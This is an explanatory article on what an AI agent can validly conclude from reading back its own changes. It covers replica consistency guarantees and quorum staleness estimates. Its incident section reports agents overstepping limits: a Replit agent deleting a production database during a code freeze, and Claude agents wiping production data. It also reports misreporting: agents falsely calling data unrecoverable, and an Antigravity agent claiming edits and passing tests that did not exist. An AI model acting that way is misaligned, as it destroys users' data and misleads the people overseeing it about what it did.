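# What an AI agent can validly conclude from reading back its own changes

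## What a read of a replicated system can show

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a file or querying a database, and other software carries them out. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's page for developers building on its Claude models, the model emits a structured request, ordinary code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation, where the model can use it to choose its next step. A request and its result together are called a tool call, and the ordinary code around the model is called the harness. Some tool calls only read, such as one that fetches a customer's record. Others write, meaning they change something outside the conversation.

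A read-back is a read that an agent makes after a change, to check that the change took effect. For example, an agent that has just set a customer's status to "active" may fetch the record again to check the status. Anthropic encourages this habit in *Getting started with loops*, which describes an agent's working cycle as gathering context, acting, checking the work and repeating if needed. Its sample instructions tell the agent not to report a change to a web page as complete just because the edit succeeded.

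When a file has only one copy, on a laptop, and nobody else is working on it, reading it back is nearly enough to confirm a change. Most databases and cloud services keep several copies of the same data, which other people and programs also change, so what a read-back proves depends on what the system guarantees about its reads. Researchers worked out much of the theory of these guarantees in the 1980s and 1990s for conventional software, which still accounts for most of the documented failures caused by stale data.

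### Why copies lag

A replica is one of several copies of the same data. If one server fails, the others can still answer, and a person with a laptop can keep working from the laptop's own copy when there is no network (Terry, Demers and colleagues, *Session Guarantees for Weakly Consistent Replicated Data*, 1994). Terry and colleagues were designing Bayou, a replicated system for mobile computers with only occasional connections, at Xerox PARC.

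A replicated system could wait to confirm each write until every replica has the new value, but then one slow link or dead machine would hold up everyone's writes. Many systems instead accept a write at one replica, reply at once, and pass the write on to the other replicas afterwards. Until it arrives, the replicas can return different values for the same read. A client that reads from a replica still missing the write gets a stale read, a state older than the latest completed write. Terry and colleagues recount that this happened to users of Grapevine, an early replicated system, after they changed their passwords. The login process would occasionally contact a server that had not yet received the new password, and the user would get an "invalid password" response with no sign that it was based on old data.

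### What systems promise

A consistency guarantee is a system's promise about which writes a read must reflect. Guarantees are easiest to understand through short histories like those below. In each, status starts as "inactive", the only writes are those shown, and the second line starts after the first has finished.

Linearizability is the strongest guarantee considered here. *Linearizability* (Herlihy and Wing, 1990) requires every operation to appear to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. More exactly, there must be one sequence of all the operations that obeys the ordinary rules of the object (a read returns the last value written) and keeps two operations in order whenever the first ended before the second began. A read therefore reflects every write that finished before the read started, whoever made it.

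```
agent    writes status = active
clerk    reads status → inactive              forbidden
```

An operation with no reply yet may count as having happened or not, whichever makes the sequence valid. So while the agent's write is in progress, the clerk may read either value. Once somebody has read "active", though, no read that starts later may return "inactive".

Linearizability is also local, which helps anyone who checks several objects. Herlihy and Wing prove that if each object in a system is linearizable, the whole system is too. Many weaker guarantees are not local, so each record can satisfy such a guarantee even when the system as a whole does not.

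Eventual consistency is much weaker. It guarantees only that if writes stop, all replicas will eventually return the same latest value, with no limit on how long that takes. Terry and colleagues break this into two requirements: every write eventually reaches every server, and all servers apply conflicting writes in the same order.

```
agent    writes status = active
agent    reads status an hour later → inactive      allowed
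```

No stale read, however late, breaks such a promise, because the copies may still converge tomorrow.

Causal consistency lies between the two. A client that has seen a write also sees every write that could have influenced it. An earlier write could have influenced a later one if the same client made both, or if the client that made the later one had already read the earlier one. Influence also carries through chains of such writes.

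```
agent    writes invoice = paid, then order = shipped
clerk    reads order → shipped, then invoice → unpaid      forbidden
```

Causal consistency prevents the clerk from seeing a shipped order with an unpaid invoice, but it doesn't limit how out of date the clerk's reads can be. The clerk may get the old values of both until the copying finishes.

Terry and colleagues instead asked what a single client needs to avoid confusion. Their guarantees apply within a session, the sequence of operations that a system treats as coming from one client. The guarantee most relevant to read-backs is read-your-writes. If a read follows a write in the same session, the server that answers the read must already have received that write.

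```
agent    writes status = active
agent    reads status → inactive              forbidden
```

The guarantee covers only which writes the server has received, and these may include somebody else's later write. If a clerk sets the status to "suspended" between the agent's write and its read, the read can return "suspended" without breaking the guarantee.

Under monotonic reads, each read in a session must come from a copy that has all the writes whose effects the session has already seen. An agent that polls a record until the new value appears, and then reads it once more, depends on this guarantee to avoid getting the old value back.

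```
agent    reads status → active (a clerk has just set it)
agent    reads status → inactive              forbidden
```

The remaining two guarantees govern how writes spread, and they protect other clients as well as the session. With monotonic writes, every server applies a session's writes in the order the session made them, so an old version of a file cannot overwrite a newer one.

```
agent    writes config = v1, then config = v2
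clerk    reads config after all copying has ended → v1      forbidden
```

Under the writes-follow-reads guarantee, a write reaches a server only after the writes that its author had read. On a replicated bulletin board, for example, readers never see a reply without the post it answers.

```
agent    reads a clerk's question, then writes an answer
visitor  reads the thread → the answer without the question      forbidden
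```

Read-your-writes applies only within a session, and Terry and colleagues leave open how a system ties operations to a session and whether several programs can share one. If a harness opens a new connection for every tool call, or gives the checking to a second agent, the system may treat the write and the read-back as belonging to different sessions, in which case the guarantee doesn't cover them. *S-Bus* (2026), a system for agents that share state, uses a delivery log to enforce a similar ordering within each session on the reads it can observe over HTTP.

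### How a client can demand a recent enough copy

To guarantee read-your-writes, a system has to track what the session has written. In the design of Terry and colleagues, each write has a unique identifier, and client software called the session manager collects the identifiers of the session's writes. Before a read, the session manager checks that the chosen server has received all of them. If not, it tries another server, and if no reachable server has them all, it reports that it cannot meet the guarantee.

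Long lists of identifiers are clumsy, so a version vector replaces them with one counter per server. Suppose the agent's write is the seventh that server A accepts. The session then records "A: 7". Server B has the vector "A: 6, B: 4, C: 2", so it has received only six of A's writes and must not answer the agent's read. Server C may answer because its vector is "A: 7, B: 3, C: 2". Every counter in the server's vector must be at least as high as the matching counter in the session's.

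This is the basic form of a version token, a value that identifies a state of the data. A client can send the token back to require a read at least that recent, or to make a write conditional on nothing having changed since. A token can also remain valid after a connection closes, so if the harness keeps it and sends it with the next tool call, the agent no longer depends on how the system defines a session. Some databases instead consult several replicas, called a quorum, for each read.

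A system cannot guarantee read-your-writes if every working server must answer every request, even when a network split keeps servers from reaching each other. This helps to explain why some systems do not offer it. In the argument given in *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees*, a client writes to one server, and then the split leaves it able to reach only another, which must answer without having received the write. Monotonic reads are still possible under these conditions if servers show a new write only once all of them have it, so that no client sees a newer state and then an older one. This would be awkward for read-backs, since the agent's own write stays invisible until the last server has it.

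### The test of a valid conclusion

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) defines knowledge in a way that can serve as a test for any read-back. The definition is for processors that exchange messages, but it fits agents with little change.

Call one complete way in which a system might behave, from start to end, a run, and let R be the set of all runs that are possible. At time t in run r, each participant has a view, which is whatever it has to go on: the messages it has sent and received, say. The definition is then:

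> Participant i knows φ at (r, t) exactly if φ is true at every point (r′, t′) in R at which i has the same view.

An agent can validly conclude something from reading back its changes only if it is true in every history that the system's guarantee permits and that matches what the agent has seen.

The system's consistency guarantee limits which runs belong to R. A linearizable system has fewer possible runs than one that guarantees only eventual consistency, so the agent has fewer histories to rule out and can conclude more from the same read. R must also be the true set of possible runs, because Halpern and Moses insist that only true things can be known. An agent that trusts documentation which overstates the guarantee has only beliefs, which may be false however carefully it reasons.

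Under this definition, a participant knows everything that follows from its view, whether or not it works it out. That is an upper limit on what the participant can validly conclude, and a language model may conclude less than this or more. The limit also falls when the view shrinks. Halpern and Moses point out that a processor whose view is only its current state can "forget", because two different pasts may lead to the same state. If a harness trims old tool results to save space, its agent can lose the record of a reply that would have excluded one of the histories.

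Even a rare exception is enough to fail the test. If a replica nearly always catches up within a second, a read-back after a minute is good evidence, and acting on it may be sensible, but the conclusion is only probable and depends on measured delays. Halpern and Moses also allow for such reasoning by putting a probability measure on the set of runs. That measure has to come from observing the system, because the guarantee of eventual consistency includes no numbers.

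*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a verifier for each action's postcondition, the statement about the world that should be true once the action has succeeded. The verifier returns true, false or unknown. It includes "unknown" because an eventually consistent system may not show an update immediately. Under the possible-histories test, "true" is correct if the postcondition holds in every history that fits the evidence, "false" if it holds in none of them, and "unknown" otherwise. A verifier that can return only true or false has to report unknown cases as false, and the agent may then repeat an action that had already worked.

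*An Epistemic Perspective on Consistency of Concurrent Computations* (Gleissenthall and Rybalchenko, 2013) defines consistency guarantees by what participants can know. A history satisfies a guarantee if a certain group, pooling everything its members have seen, does not know that the history breaks the object's ordinary rules. For sequential consistency, which preserves each client's own order of operations but ignores real time between clients, the group consists of the clients. For linearizability, the group must also include an observer who sees which operations ended before others began.

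In the first history above, the agent writes "active" and the clerk afterwards reads "inactive". The agent and the clerk could compare complete logs and find nothing wrong, because the logs would look the same if the clerk had read first. They can detect the stale read only with a common clock or some other record of the order. An agent that compares logs with other agents to check whether a system has violated its guarantee therefore needs timestamps it can trust.

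### One write, one read, three histories

Suppose a customer record has the status "inactive" and lives on two replicas. An agent sends a request to the first replica to set the status to "active". Its tool throws away the response code, so the agent learns that the request has finished but not how it went. The agent then reads the record from the second replica and gets "inactive". At least three histories fit:

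1. The first replica applied the write and has not yet copied it to the second.
2. The first replica rejected the write, perhaps because the agent lacked a permission, and nothing changed anywhere.
3. The first replica applied the write and copied it across, and then somebody else set the status back to "inactive".

The agent sees the same thing in all three cases, so it can't tell whether its write succeeded. Sending the write again is harmless if the copy is merely late and pointless if the agent lacks permission. If somebody deliberately switched the customer off, sending it again reverses that person's decision.

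Agents ordinarily work under these conditions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) lists lagging replicas and changes by other actors among the reasons why the state an agent saw may differ from the state it acts on. Overwrites can easily happen when several agents share data. In a small controlled test in *S-Bus*, four agents wrote to the same key at the same time under a last-write-wins rule, and silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials.

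Each extra piece of information strikes out particular histories.

| What the agent also has | Not yet copied | Rejected | Overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only eventual consistency | possible | possible | possible |
| Read-your-writes, same session | excluded | possible | possible |
| Linearizability | excluded | possible | possible |
| A success reply | possible | excluded | possible |
| A success reply and either of the two stronger guarantees | excluded | excluded | possible |

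Read-your-writes rules out the late copy because the replica that answers must already have the session's accepted writes. It does not rule out rejection, since a rejected write is not among the accepted ones. Linearizability rules out the late copy for every client, including a second agent checking from a different session. A success reply rules out rejection if "success" means the system applied the write. Some services send a similar reply when they have only queued the request, and that reply does not rule out rejection.

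With a success reply and one of the stronger guarantees, an overwrite is the only remaining explanation for a read of "inactive", so the agent can validly conclude that another write displaced its own. In a linearizable system, that other write cannot have finished before the agent's began. In a weakly consistent system it may have, because servers may order writes by timestamp, and Terry and colleagues note that this order need not match the actual times. For example, a clerk's change from a minute earlier can replace the agent's newer one if the server that stamped it has a fast clock.

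If the agent is also sure that nobody else can write to the record, then no history fits what it read, and one of its assumptions must be wrong. The read cannot show whether the service failed to keep its promise, the session changed between the calls, or there is another writer.

A lost reply leaves the agent with more uncertainty than a discarded one. If the request timed out, there is a fourth possible history, in which the write is still on its way. More generally, Halpern and Moses explain that when a network does not guarantee delivery, a sender that gets no reply has to consider it possible that none of its messages arrived. Linearizability does not help, because an operation without a reply may take effect at any later point. The agent can read an up-to-date "inactive", conclude that the write failed, and be wrong a second later when the write takes effect. Read-your-writes does not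 help either, at least in the design of Terry and colleagues, where the session manager gets a write's identifier from the server's reply. Without that identifier, it cannot require the next server to have the write.

### When the expected value comes back

An agent that sets a status to "active" and then reads "active" can't conclude from the read alone that its own write succeeded. For linearizable registers, Herlihy and Wing prove a theorem that they summarise as "Every value read was written, but not overwritten." The theorem guarantees that somebody wrote the value but doesn't identify the writer. The agent's write may have failed for lack of a permission, and a clerk with that permission may have set the same status a moment later.

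Whether this matters depends on the postcondition. If the task was to make sure the customer is active, reading "active" is enough, at least for the moment of the read. It is not enough if the agent is going to report that it activated the customer, or if its write was also supposed to trigger something else, such as a welcome message. Writes that add something are the harder case. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for running several agents at once, separates writes that simply set a value from writes whose effect builds on what was there before, such as creating an entry under a number that the server assigns. Repeating the first kind is harmless, but creating an entry again produces a second one. An agent that sent one request to create an entry, lost the reply and now finds one entry on the list cannot tell from the count whether that entry is its own.

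The agent can solve this problem by storing a fresh random identifier, which no other actor would write, in the same write as the status. If it later reads that identifier back, it can rule out that the system rejected the write. Terry and colleagues use the same technique, giving each write a globally unique identifier.

If the agent finds its marker, the system applied its write and the replica that answered has received it, though other replicas may still be behind. If the marker is missing, all three histories from the previous example remain possible. The marker may also outlast the change it came with. When a clerk's program loads the whole record, alters the status and saves everything again, it saves the agent's marker too. The marker then still shows that the agent's write once took effect, but the status next to it is no longer the one the agent wrote.

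### A read describes a past moment

A read shows only a past state of the system. In a linearizable system, the value was correct at some instant between the start and end of the read; in a weaker system, it may date from well before that. The value can then change while the agent works on its next step. Lyu and colleagues put the length of an agent's transaction at seconds to minutes, against milliseconds for a typical database transaction, and observe that a value, once read, stays in the agent's context as a fixed premise. Unless something prompts the agent to read again, it keeps treating the old value as current.

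In one case measured on a live cluster run by Kubernetes, software that manages groups of servers, a faulty update had left several services on a bad version of their program. Agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to prepare a small trial copy of one of the services, matching whatever version that service was running. About 4.5 seconds into the run, B correctly read the service's version as the bad one, and at 6.1 seconds it created the matching copy. At 8.2 seconds A repaired the original, so the copy stopped matching it after two seconds, even though no replica had lagged at any point. Both agents reported success. A's closing check listed the new copy, but A judged it to be outside its task.

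*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) calls a property stable if, once true, it stays true in every state the system can reach from there. Its examples include "computation has terminated" and "the system is deadlocked". A read supports a claim about the present only if the property is stable. "The status is active" is not stable, because the status can change after the read, but "the status was active at some point" and "the system applied the agent's write" are, because later events do not alter what happened. The stronger claim "the agent's write is still in the database" is stable only if the system never deletes or loses writes.

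Numbering can often turn an unstable fact into a stable one. Chandy and Lamport note that "the system is deadlocked" isn't stable if somebody can break the deadlock and restart the work, whereas "the kth computational phase has terminated" is stable for any given k. An agent can use version numbers in the same way. "The configuration is the one I wrote" may become false at any moment. But if version numbers only go up and each number always refers to the same contents, "version 8 is the one I wrote" stays true, and so does "the configuration has reached at least version 8". The agent can't conclude from either statement that version 8 is in use now.

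Checks that cover several objects can also go wrong because they read the objects at different moments. Chandy and Lamport illustrate this with two processes that pass a single token back and forth. An observer records that the first process has the token. The process then sends it, and the observer records the token in the channel. Together, the records show two tokens, though the system has only ever had one. If the observer instead records the empty channel before the send and the process after it, the records show none. In the same way, an agent that reads the sender's account, waits, and then reads the recipient's can find money missing or doubled, even though each read was correct.

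Their algorithm avoids this by sending marker messages through the channels, so that the recorded pieces fit together. The system may never have been in the combined state, but it could have reached that state from the one in which the recording began, and could have gone on from it to the one in which the recording ended. This is enough to check stable properties. If a stable property holds in the recorded state, it still holds when the recording ends. If it does not hold there, it did not hold when the recording began, but it may have become true since.

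The same asymmetry applies to a lagging replica. If an old copy shows that a data migration has finished, and finished migrations do not restart, the agent can conclude that the migration is finished now. If the old copy shows the migration still running, the agent knows only that it was running at the moment the copy reflects, which on an eventually consistent system may be any length of time ago.

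## The Gemini CLI and Replit incidents

In July 2025 a user lost a set of files while using Gemini CLI on an ordinary computer, where reading back a change is most reliable. The agent had apparently skipped the simple check of listing the directory where a new folder should have been.

### How Gemini CLI lost a folder of files

Gemini CLI is Google's command-line coding agent, and it can run shell commands on the user's computer. Slashdot describes the user in this case, Anuraag Gupta, as a product lead at the security firm Cyware and not a developer. According to dev.ua, Gupta set up a test environment out of curiosity about the Replit case discussed below. Gupta later wrote a blog post and filed issue 4586 in the project's public bug tracker. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1178*, the Japanese version of its entry on the case, links to the issue and to a log that the editors call a "purported"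 record of the full conversation.

WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) gives the order of events, and a Hacker News discussion mirrored on frontpage quotes several of the commands and messages:

1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in, and to move the files in it to "anuraag_xyz project".
2. The agent found that it could not rename a folder it was running in. It proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files.
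3. It ran `mkdir` to create the folder one level up, and carried on as if that had worked.
4. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk stands for every file in the current folder, and the two dots for the folder above.
5. It found the subfolders still in place, since the asterisk covers only files, and tried to move them separately.
6. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo its changes. The agent searched, found nothing and reported the files lost.

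Gupta's explanation depends on the fact that the Windows `move` command can also rename files. If the destination is an existing folder, the command puts the file in it. If nothing of that name exists, the command uses the destination as the file's new name. For example, if a folder holds a.txt, b.txt and c.txt, and `mkdir` has failed to create the destination folder, moving a.txt turns it into a file called "anuraag_xyz project". Moving b.txt to the same name replaces that file, and moving c.txt then replaces b.txt, so only the last file survives.

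The files may not have been overwritten. Gupta wrote the analysis with the help of AI and disclosed having "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line. One commenter in the frontpage thread objected that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name and stops with an error. Another maintained that such a move creates the missing folder. Either behaviour would have left the files intact, so neither explains the loss. A commenter who had studied the log raised a better objection, that overwriting would have left one file called "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop and the command output showed no such file. The log therefore supports only the conclusion that the files left the project folder and did not turn up where Gupta and the agent looked.

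In its closing message, the agent said that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful. A command that fails silently leaves the same output as one that works, so the agent was inferring the failure from what came later, and "likely" was the right word. The agent also said that the files had gone to "an unknown location", that it could not search outside the project directory, and that the failure was irreversible. The last claim doesn't follow from the other two, because the agent knew only that the files were no longer in the one folder it could see.

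### Would a directory listing have helped?

Gupta concluded that the agent should have made a "read-after-write" check to confirm that `mkdir` had worked. This is correct if `mkdir` did fail, because the command `dir ..` lists the parent folder, and the new folder would have been missing from the list. There was no replica that could lag behind and nobody else was working on the machine, so the agent could have concluded that the folder didn't exist and stopped before moving anything.

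| Result of listing the folder above | What the agent can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| New folder missing | `mkdir` did not create it there | why it failed, or whether it created a folder somewhere else |
| New folder present | the folder exists at that moment | whether the move will put the files into it intact |
| Listing refused | nothing about the folder | whether it exists |

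A refusal was a real possibility, since the agent had reported that it could not search outside the project directory. The middle row matters if Gupta's explanation is wrong. Another commenter suspected that Gemini CLI had mishandled a destination outside its project folder and deleted the files instead of moving them. In that case the new folder might well have existed, and the listing would have given the agent a reason to go ahead.

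The agent also seems to have made one read after a write. It must have looked at the project folder after the first move, because it discovered that the subfolders were still there. The files were gone from the folder, which is consistent with a successful move but also with overwriting or deletion. The postcondition of a move is that the files are absent from the old location and present in the new one with the same contents. An agent that moves a single file and then checks both locations risks only that file. It can also copy everything, compare the copies with the originals, and delete the originals last.

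Some safeguards need no read-back. A command's exit code normally shows whether it worked, with zero meaning success. If `mkdir` returned an error code and either the harness or the model ignored it, checking that code would have been enough to detect the failure. A commenter also tested `move` with a backslash at the end of the destination, which marks it as a folder, and the move failed because the folder did not exist. This works like a conditional write, which the system applies only if a stated condition holds at that moment. It is safer than listing the folder and then moving the file, because nothing can change between the check and the action.

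Reading the disk has exposed a false report in at least one other case. *Antigravity bug*, written by a user of Antigravity, another Google coding tool, describes how its agent claimed to have changed files and produced a detailed printout of passing tests. The user checked the project's files six times and found none of the claimed changes. The agent could have made the same check.

### Replit and the data that could not be restored

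About a week before Gupta's experiment became public, an agent on Replit, a service for building and hosting software, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not restore the data. Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again* recounts that Lemkin tried it anyway and the data returned. In the meantime, Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* had reported a version of the false claim, saying that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost.

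No read of the database could have supported the agent's claim. A query can show that the rows are gone, but an empty table looks the same whether or not a backup exists elsewhere. To find out whether the data was recoverable, the agent needed to list the available backups or, better, try restoring one into a separate copy.

Reading the documentation might not have settled the matter either. The Stack quoted a description of rollback that covers "any database changes" but also refers to "your entire development environment", and Lemkin had lost production data, the data behind the live service. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a statement carried by NDTV that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database", and that the company was working to separate the two. If development and production shared a database at the time, rolling back development would also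 have restored the production data. That would explain why Lemkin's rollback worked, but Masad's statement does not confirm that they shared one.

The correct answer has since changed. According to Replit's page on checkpoints, a rollback now leaves the database unchanged by default. Users can choose to include the development database, but they must restore the production database through a separate procedure. An agent would now be right to tell its user that "an ordinary rollback will not restore production", but still wrong to call the data lost, because Replit keeps a history of both databases.

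The Gemini and Replit agents both said that data was permanently lost when they had evidence only that it was missing from the place they had checked. Such a claim can cause further harm, because a user who believes it may stop looking for the data or start rebuilding on top of whatever is left. Both agents could validly have reported that the data was missing from that place and that they had not tested any way of recovering it.

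### Reading the wrong database

In late July 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, had wiped the live database of a personal website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to July 28. The published accounts are based on this one developer's post, but they agree on the command that deleted the data.

The developer had connected the agent directly to the production database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, which changes a database's structure through migrations, files of commands that run in order. To work out what the structure should be, older versions of Prisma replay all the migrations in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, as Madden explains on the company's blog in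 *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026). The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the production database's address as the address of the shadow database.

Prisma wiped all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated set of migrations. The losses included nearly 130 records of software tools, 21 page configurations, and the site's users and reviews (Antipov, 2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*). Two tables disappeared completely because the old migrations did not include them. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources.

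Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. That is plausible, but the reported command shows only which address the agent supplied. The agent may have thought the address belonged to a test database, or it may have known the database was live and misunderstood what the option does. The accounts also don't mention any attempt to identify the database before the command ran.

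If the agent did believe it was working on a disposable copy, it could have checked whether Prisma had emptied the database and rebuilt the tables in the old migrations. Once the rebuild had finished, current and correct reads would have confirmed this, falsely assuring the agent that all was well. The same could have happened with a linearizable database, because linearizability doesn't guarantee that the agent is reading the database it has in mind. The agent did notice something within a few minutes. It wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Antipov does not report what alerted it.

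A read-back usually goes to the same address as the write, so any mistake in the address affects both. In Prisma's new version, for example, each migration includes a check to run afterwards, such as whether a newly added column exists. The check uses the migration's own connection, so it would also pass if the migration had run on the wrong database.

Prisma 8 also checks the database before running a migration. Every database carries a marker that records which version of the planned structure it has, and Prisma 8 doesn't run the migration if the marker doesn't match the migration's starting version. Madden presents this as protection against a wrong connection string (the address and login details a program uses to reach a database), but it only works if the wrong database is at a different version. A test database and a production database at the same version have the same marker, so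 the migration would run on either. Prisma 8 prevents the July accident more directly, because it no longer uses a shadow database.

To tell the two databases apart, an agent has to read something that differs between them, such as a stored label naming the environment. It also has to get the expected answer from somewhere other than the setting it is testing. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent at the company that picked up production credentials from a settings file that happened to be in scope. Without that file, the same Prisma command would have reached a harmless local database. If the agent had checked the database's address against the file, the two would have matched even though it was connected to production.

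The company's investigation also shows how a read can be useful after the event. The investigators considered whether the automated system that applies migrations to production was responsible. A successful run would have left entries in the table where Prisma records completed migrations, but the table's state was inconsistent with this, so they could rule out such a run. An agent can use a marker stored with its own write in a similar way.

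Agents have also destroyed production systems while working on test ones. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a company's production database and its volume-level backups with a single request, according to the founder, lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* reports that the agent had run into a credential mismatch in a test environment and tried to fix it by itself. When asked to explain, the agent said it had acted without verifying. That reply is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, but the deletion shows that no effective check of the target protected the production data.

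### Has a stale read ever misled an agent?

None of these accounts establishes that a lagging replica misled the agent, and there appears to be no publicly documented incident in which one did. In the Replit case, the agent told Lemkin that it had seen "empty database queries" before it acted. A stale read could produce an empty result, but so could a failed query, a query to the wrong database or a table that really was empty. Nothing published about the case favours a stale read over the other explanations. The Kubernetes experiment by Lyu and colleagues comes closer. One agent copied a service shortly before another repaired it, but the first agent's read was correct when it was made and only became outdated afterwards.

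The lack of known cases is poor evidence that stale reads are harmless to agents. A deleted database is obvious to its owner, but after a stale read the replica usually catches up before anyone looks. To prove a stale read occurred, an investigator would need to know which replica served it, which writes that replica had received at the time, and when the earlier write had finished. A log of the agent's commands and their results contains none of this. In conventional software, engineers have measured replication lag directly.

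## How often replicated databases return old data

When an agent reads back a change and doesn't see it, the agent has to judge whether the write failed or the database returned old data. This judgment depends partly on how often the latter happens. For databases modelled on Amazon's Dynamo, a short formula gives a first estimate, and researchers have refined that estimate using delays measured in production systems.

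### Quorums in Dynamo

Amazon built Dynamo to store things like shopping carts, which customers had to be able to change even while servers were failing. DeCandia, Hastorun and colleagues described the design in a paper that appears in full in All Things Distributed's *Amazon's Dynamo* (2007). Each service that uses Dynamo chooses three numbers:

- N, how many replicas store each item
- W, how many replicas must confirm a write before it counts as successful
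- R, how many replicas must answer a read before the client gets a result

One server coordinates each request. For a write, it sends the new version to all N replicas and reports success once W of them have it. The others usually get the write slightly later. For a read, it queries all N replicas, waits for the first R responses and returns the newest version among them.

If R + W > N, at least one replica that confirmed a write must be among those that answer a later read. DeCandia and colleagues give N = 3, W = 2 and R = 2 as a common choice at Amazon. With these values, at most one replica can lack a successful write, so any two replicas include one that has it.

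Many operators give up this overlap because waiting for fewer replicas is faster. Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues (2012) found in *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums* that Cassandra, an open-source database based on Dynamo, defaulted to N = 3 and R = W = 1. LinkedIn used the same settings in its Dynamo-style database for applications that needed very quick answers.

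### When overlapping sets are not enough

Overlap alone does not make a database linearizable. Golab, Rahman and colleagues, writing in ACM Queue in 2014, explain that R + W > N is sufficient if reads and writes never happen at the same time, but not otherwise. Suppose an agent's write has reached only one of three replicas so far:

```
agent    starts writing status = active; one replica has it
clerk    reads that replica and another → active
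visitor  then reads the other two → inactive
```

Linearizability forbids this result because the visitor's read started after the clerk had already seen "active". The overlap rule still allows it because the write had not yet reached W replicas.

To prevent this, a read has to copy the newest value it finds to enough other replicas before it returns. Dynamo makes such repairs only after replying to the client. According to the online handbook *Quorums and Replication*, Cassandra now makes them before replying, so a later quorum read can't return an older value.

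The coordinator must also be able to tell which version is newest. When two clients change a Dynamo item at the same time, the system may keep both versions and return both, leaving the application to merge them. Amazon's shopping cart merged them in a way that never lost an added item, but deleted items could reappear. An agent could therefore delete an item, correctly confirm that it was gone, and later find it back in the cart. Such conflicts were rare. Over 24 hours, 99.94% of the cart service's requests got exactly one version, though this figure does not measure how many of those versions were out of date.

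A third condition is that reads and writes use the same N replicas. Dynamo relaxes this to keep accepting writes during failures, an arrangement called a sloppy quorum. Suppose an item belongs on servers A, B and C, but A and B are unreachable. C and a stand-in, D, can confirm the write, and D passes it on when the missing servers return. Until D has done so, a read answered by A and B misses the write, even though two servers had confirmed it.

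A write that fails because it reached too few replicas can still survive on the ones it did reach. DataStax's *How are consistent read and write operations handled?*, a page of older Cassandra documentation, describes a write that needs only one confirmation and times out, after which reads may return either the old value or the new one.

### The chance of missing a write

Suppose that exactly W of the N replicas have a write, and that each read uses R replicas picked at random. There are C(N, R) possible sets of R replicas, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The read misses the write only if all R replicas come from the N − W that lack it, which can happen in C(N − W, R) ways. So:

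```
chance of a miss = C(N − W, R) / C(N, R)
```

With three replicas, this gives:

| R | W | Sets that lack the write | All possible sets | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

With many replicas, a read can be very unlikely to miss a write even if the replicas read and the replicas written aren't guaranteed to overlap. Bailis and colleagues give the example of N = 100 and R = W = 30, where about two reads in a million miss the write. But they found that real databases usually kept only one to three copies of the data.

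They also extend the formula to several versions. If each write reaches its own random set of replicas, a read misses all of the last k writes with the probability of missing one write, raised to the power k. For N = 3 and R = W = 1, a read misses the latest write with probability 2/3, the latest two with probability 4/9 and the latest ten with probability below 2%. An agent can use this if it numbers its versions. If it wrote version 8 and others have since written 9 and 10, a read that returns any of the three confirms that the record has reached at least version 8. The chance that a read returns none of them is 8/27, or about 30%.

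### How the chance falls with time

The formula assumes that the write never spreads beyond the first W replicas. In Dynamo it normally goes on to reach the others, so the chance of a miss falls with every millisecond that the reader waits. Let p(c, t) be the probability that exactly c replicas have the write at time t after its confirmation. Then:

```
chance of a miss at time t = sum over c from W to N of  p(c, t) × C(N − c, R) / C(N, R)
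```

Suppose that a tenth of a second after a write with W = 1, there is an 80% chance that all three replicas have it, a 15% chance that two do and a 5% chance that only one does. A read of a single replica then misses the write with probability 0.15 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 2/3, or about 8%.

Finding p(c, t) is difficult. Bailis and colleagues simulated four delays: a write travelling to a replica, its confirmation coming back, a read request travelling to a replica, and the answer coming back. A replica gives a stale answer if the read request reaches it before the write does, and the client gets stale data if the first R answers are all stale. To test the simulator, they ran Cassandra on three servers, added artificial delays and made 50,000 writes for each combination of delays. The predicted chance of a current read differed from the measured one by an average of 0.28% (root mean square error).

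They then used delay statistics from LinkedIn and from Yammer, which ran private social networks for companies. A fourth case added 75 milliseconds to messages between distant data centres. With N = 3 and R = W = 1, the results were:

| Setting | Chance of a miss immediately after the write | Wait until the chance falls to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, solid-state drives | 2.6% | 1.85 ms |
| LinkedIn, spinning disks | 56.1% | 45.5 ms |
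| Yammer | 10.7% | 1,364 ms |
| Distant data centres | 67% | 113 ms |

In the last row, the immediate result matches the 2/3 from the simple formula, because only the nearest replica has the write when the client gets its confirmation. With solid-state drives, the other two replicas get the write at almost the same moment.

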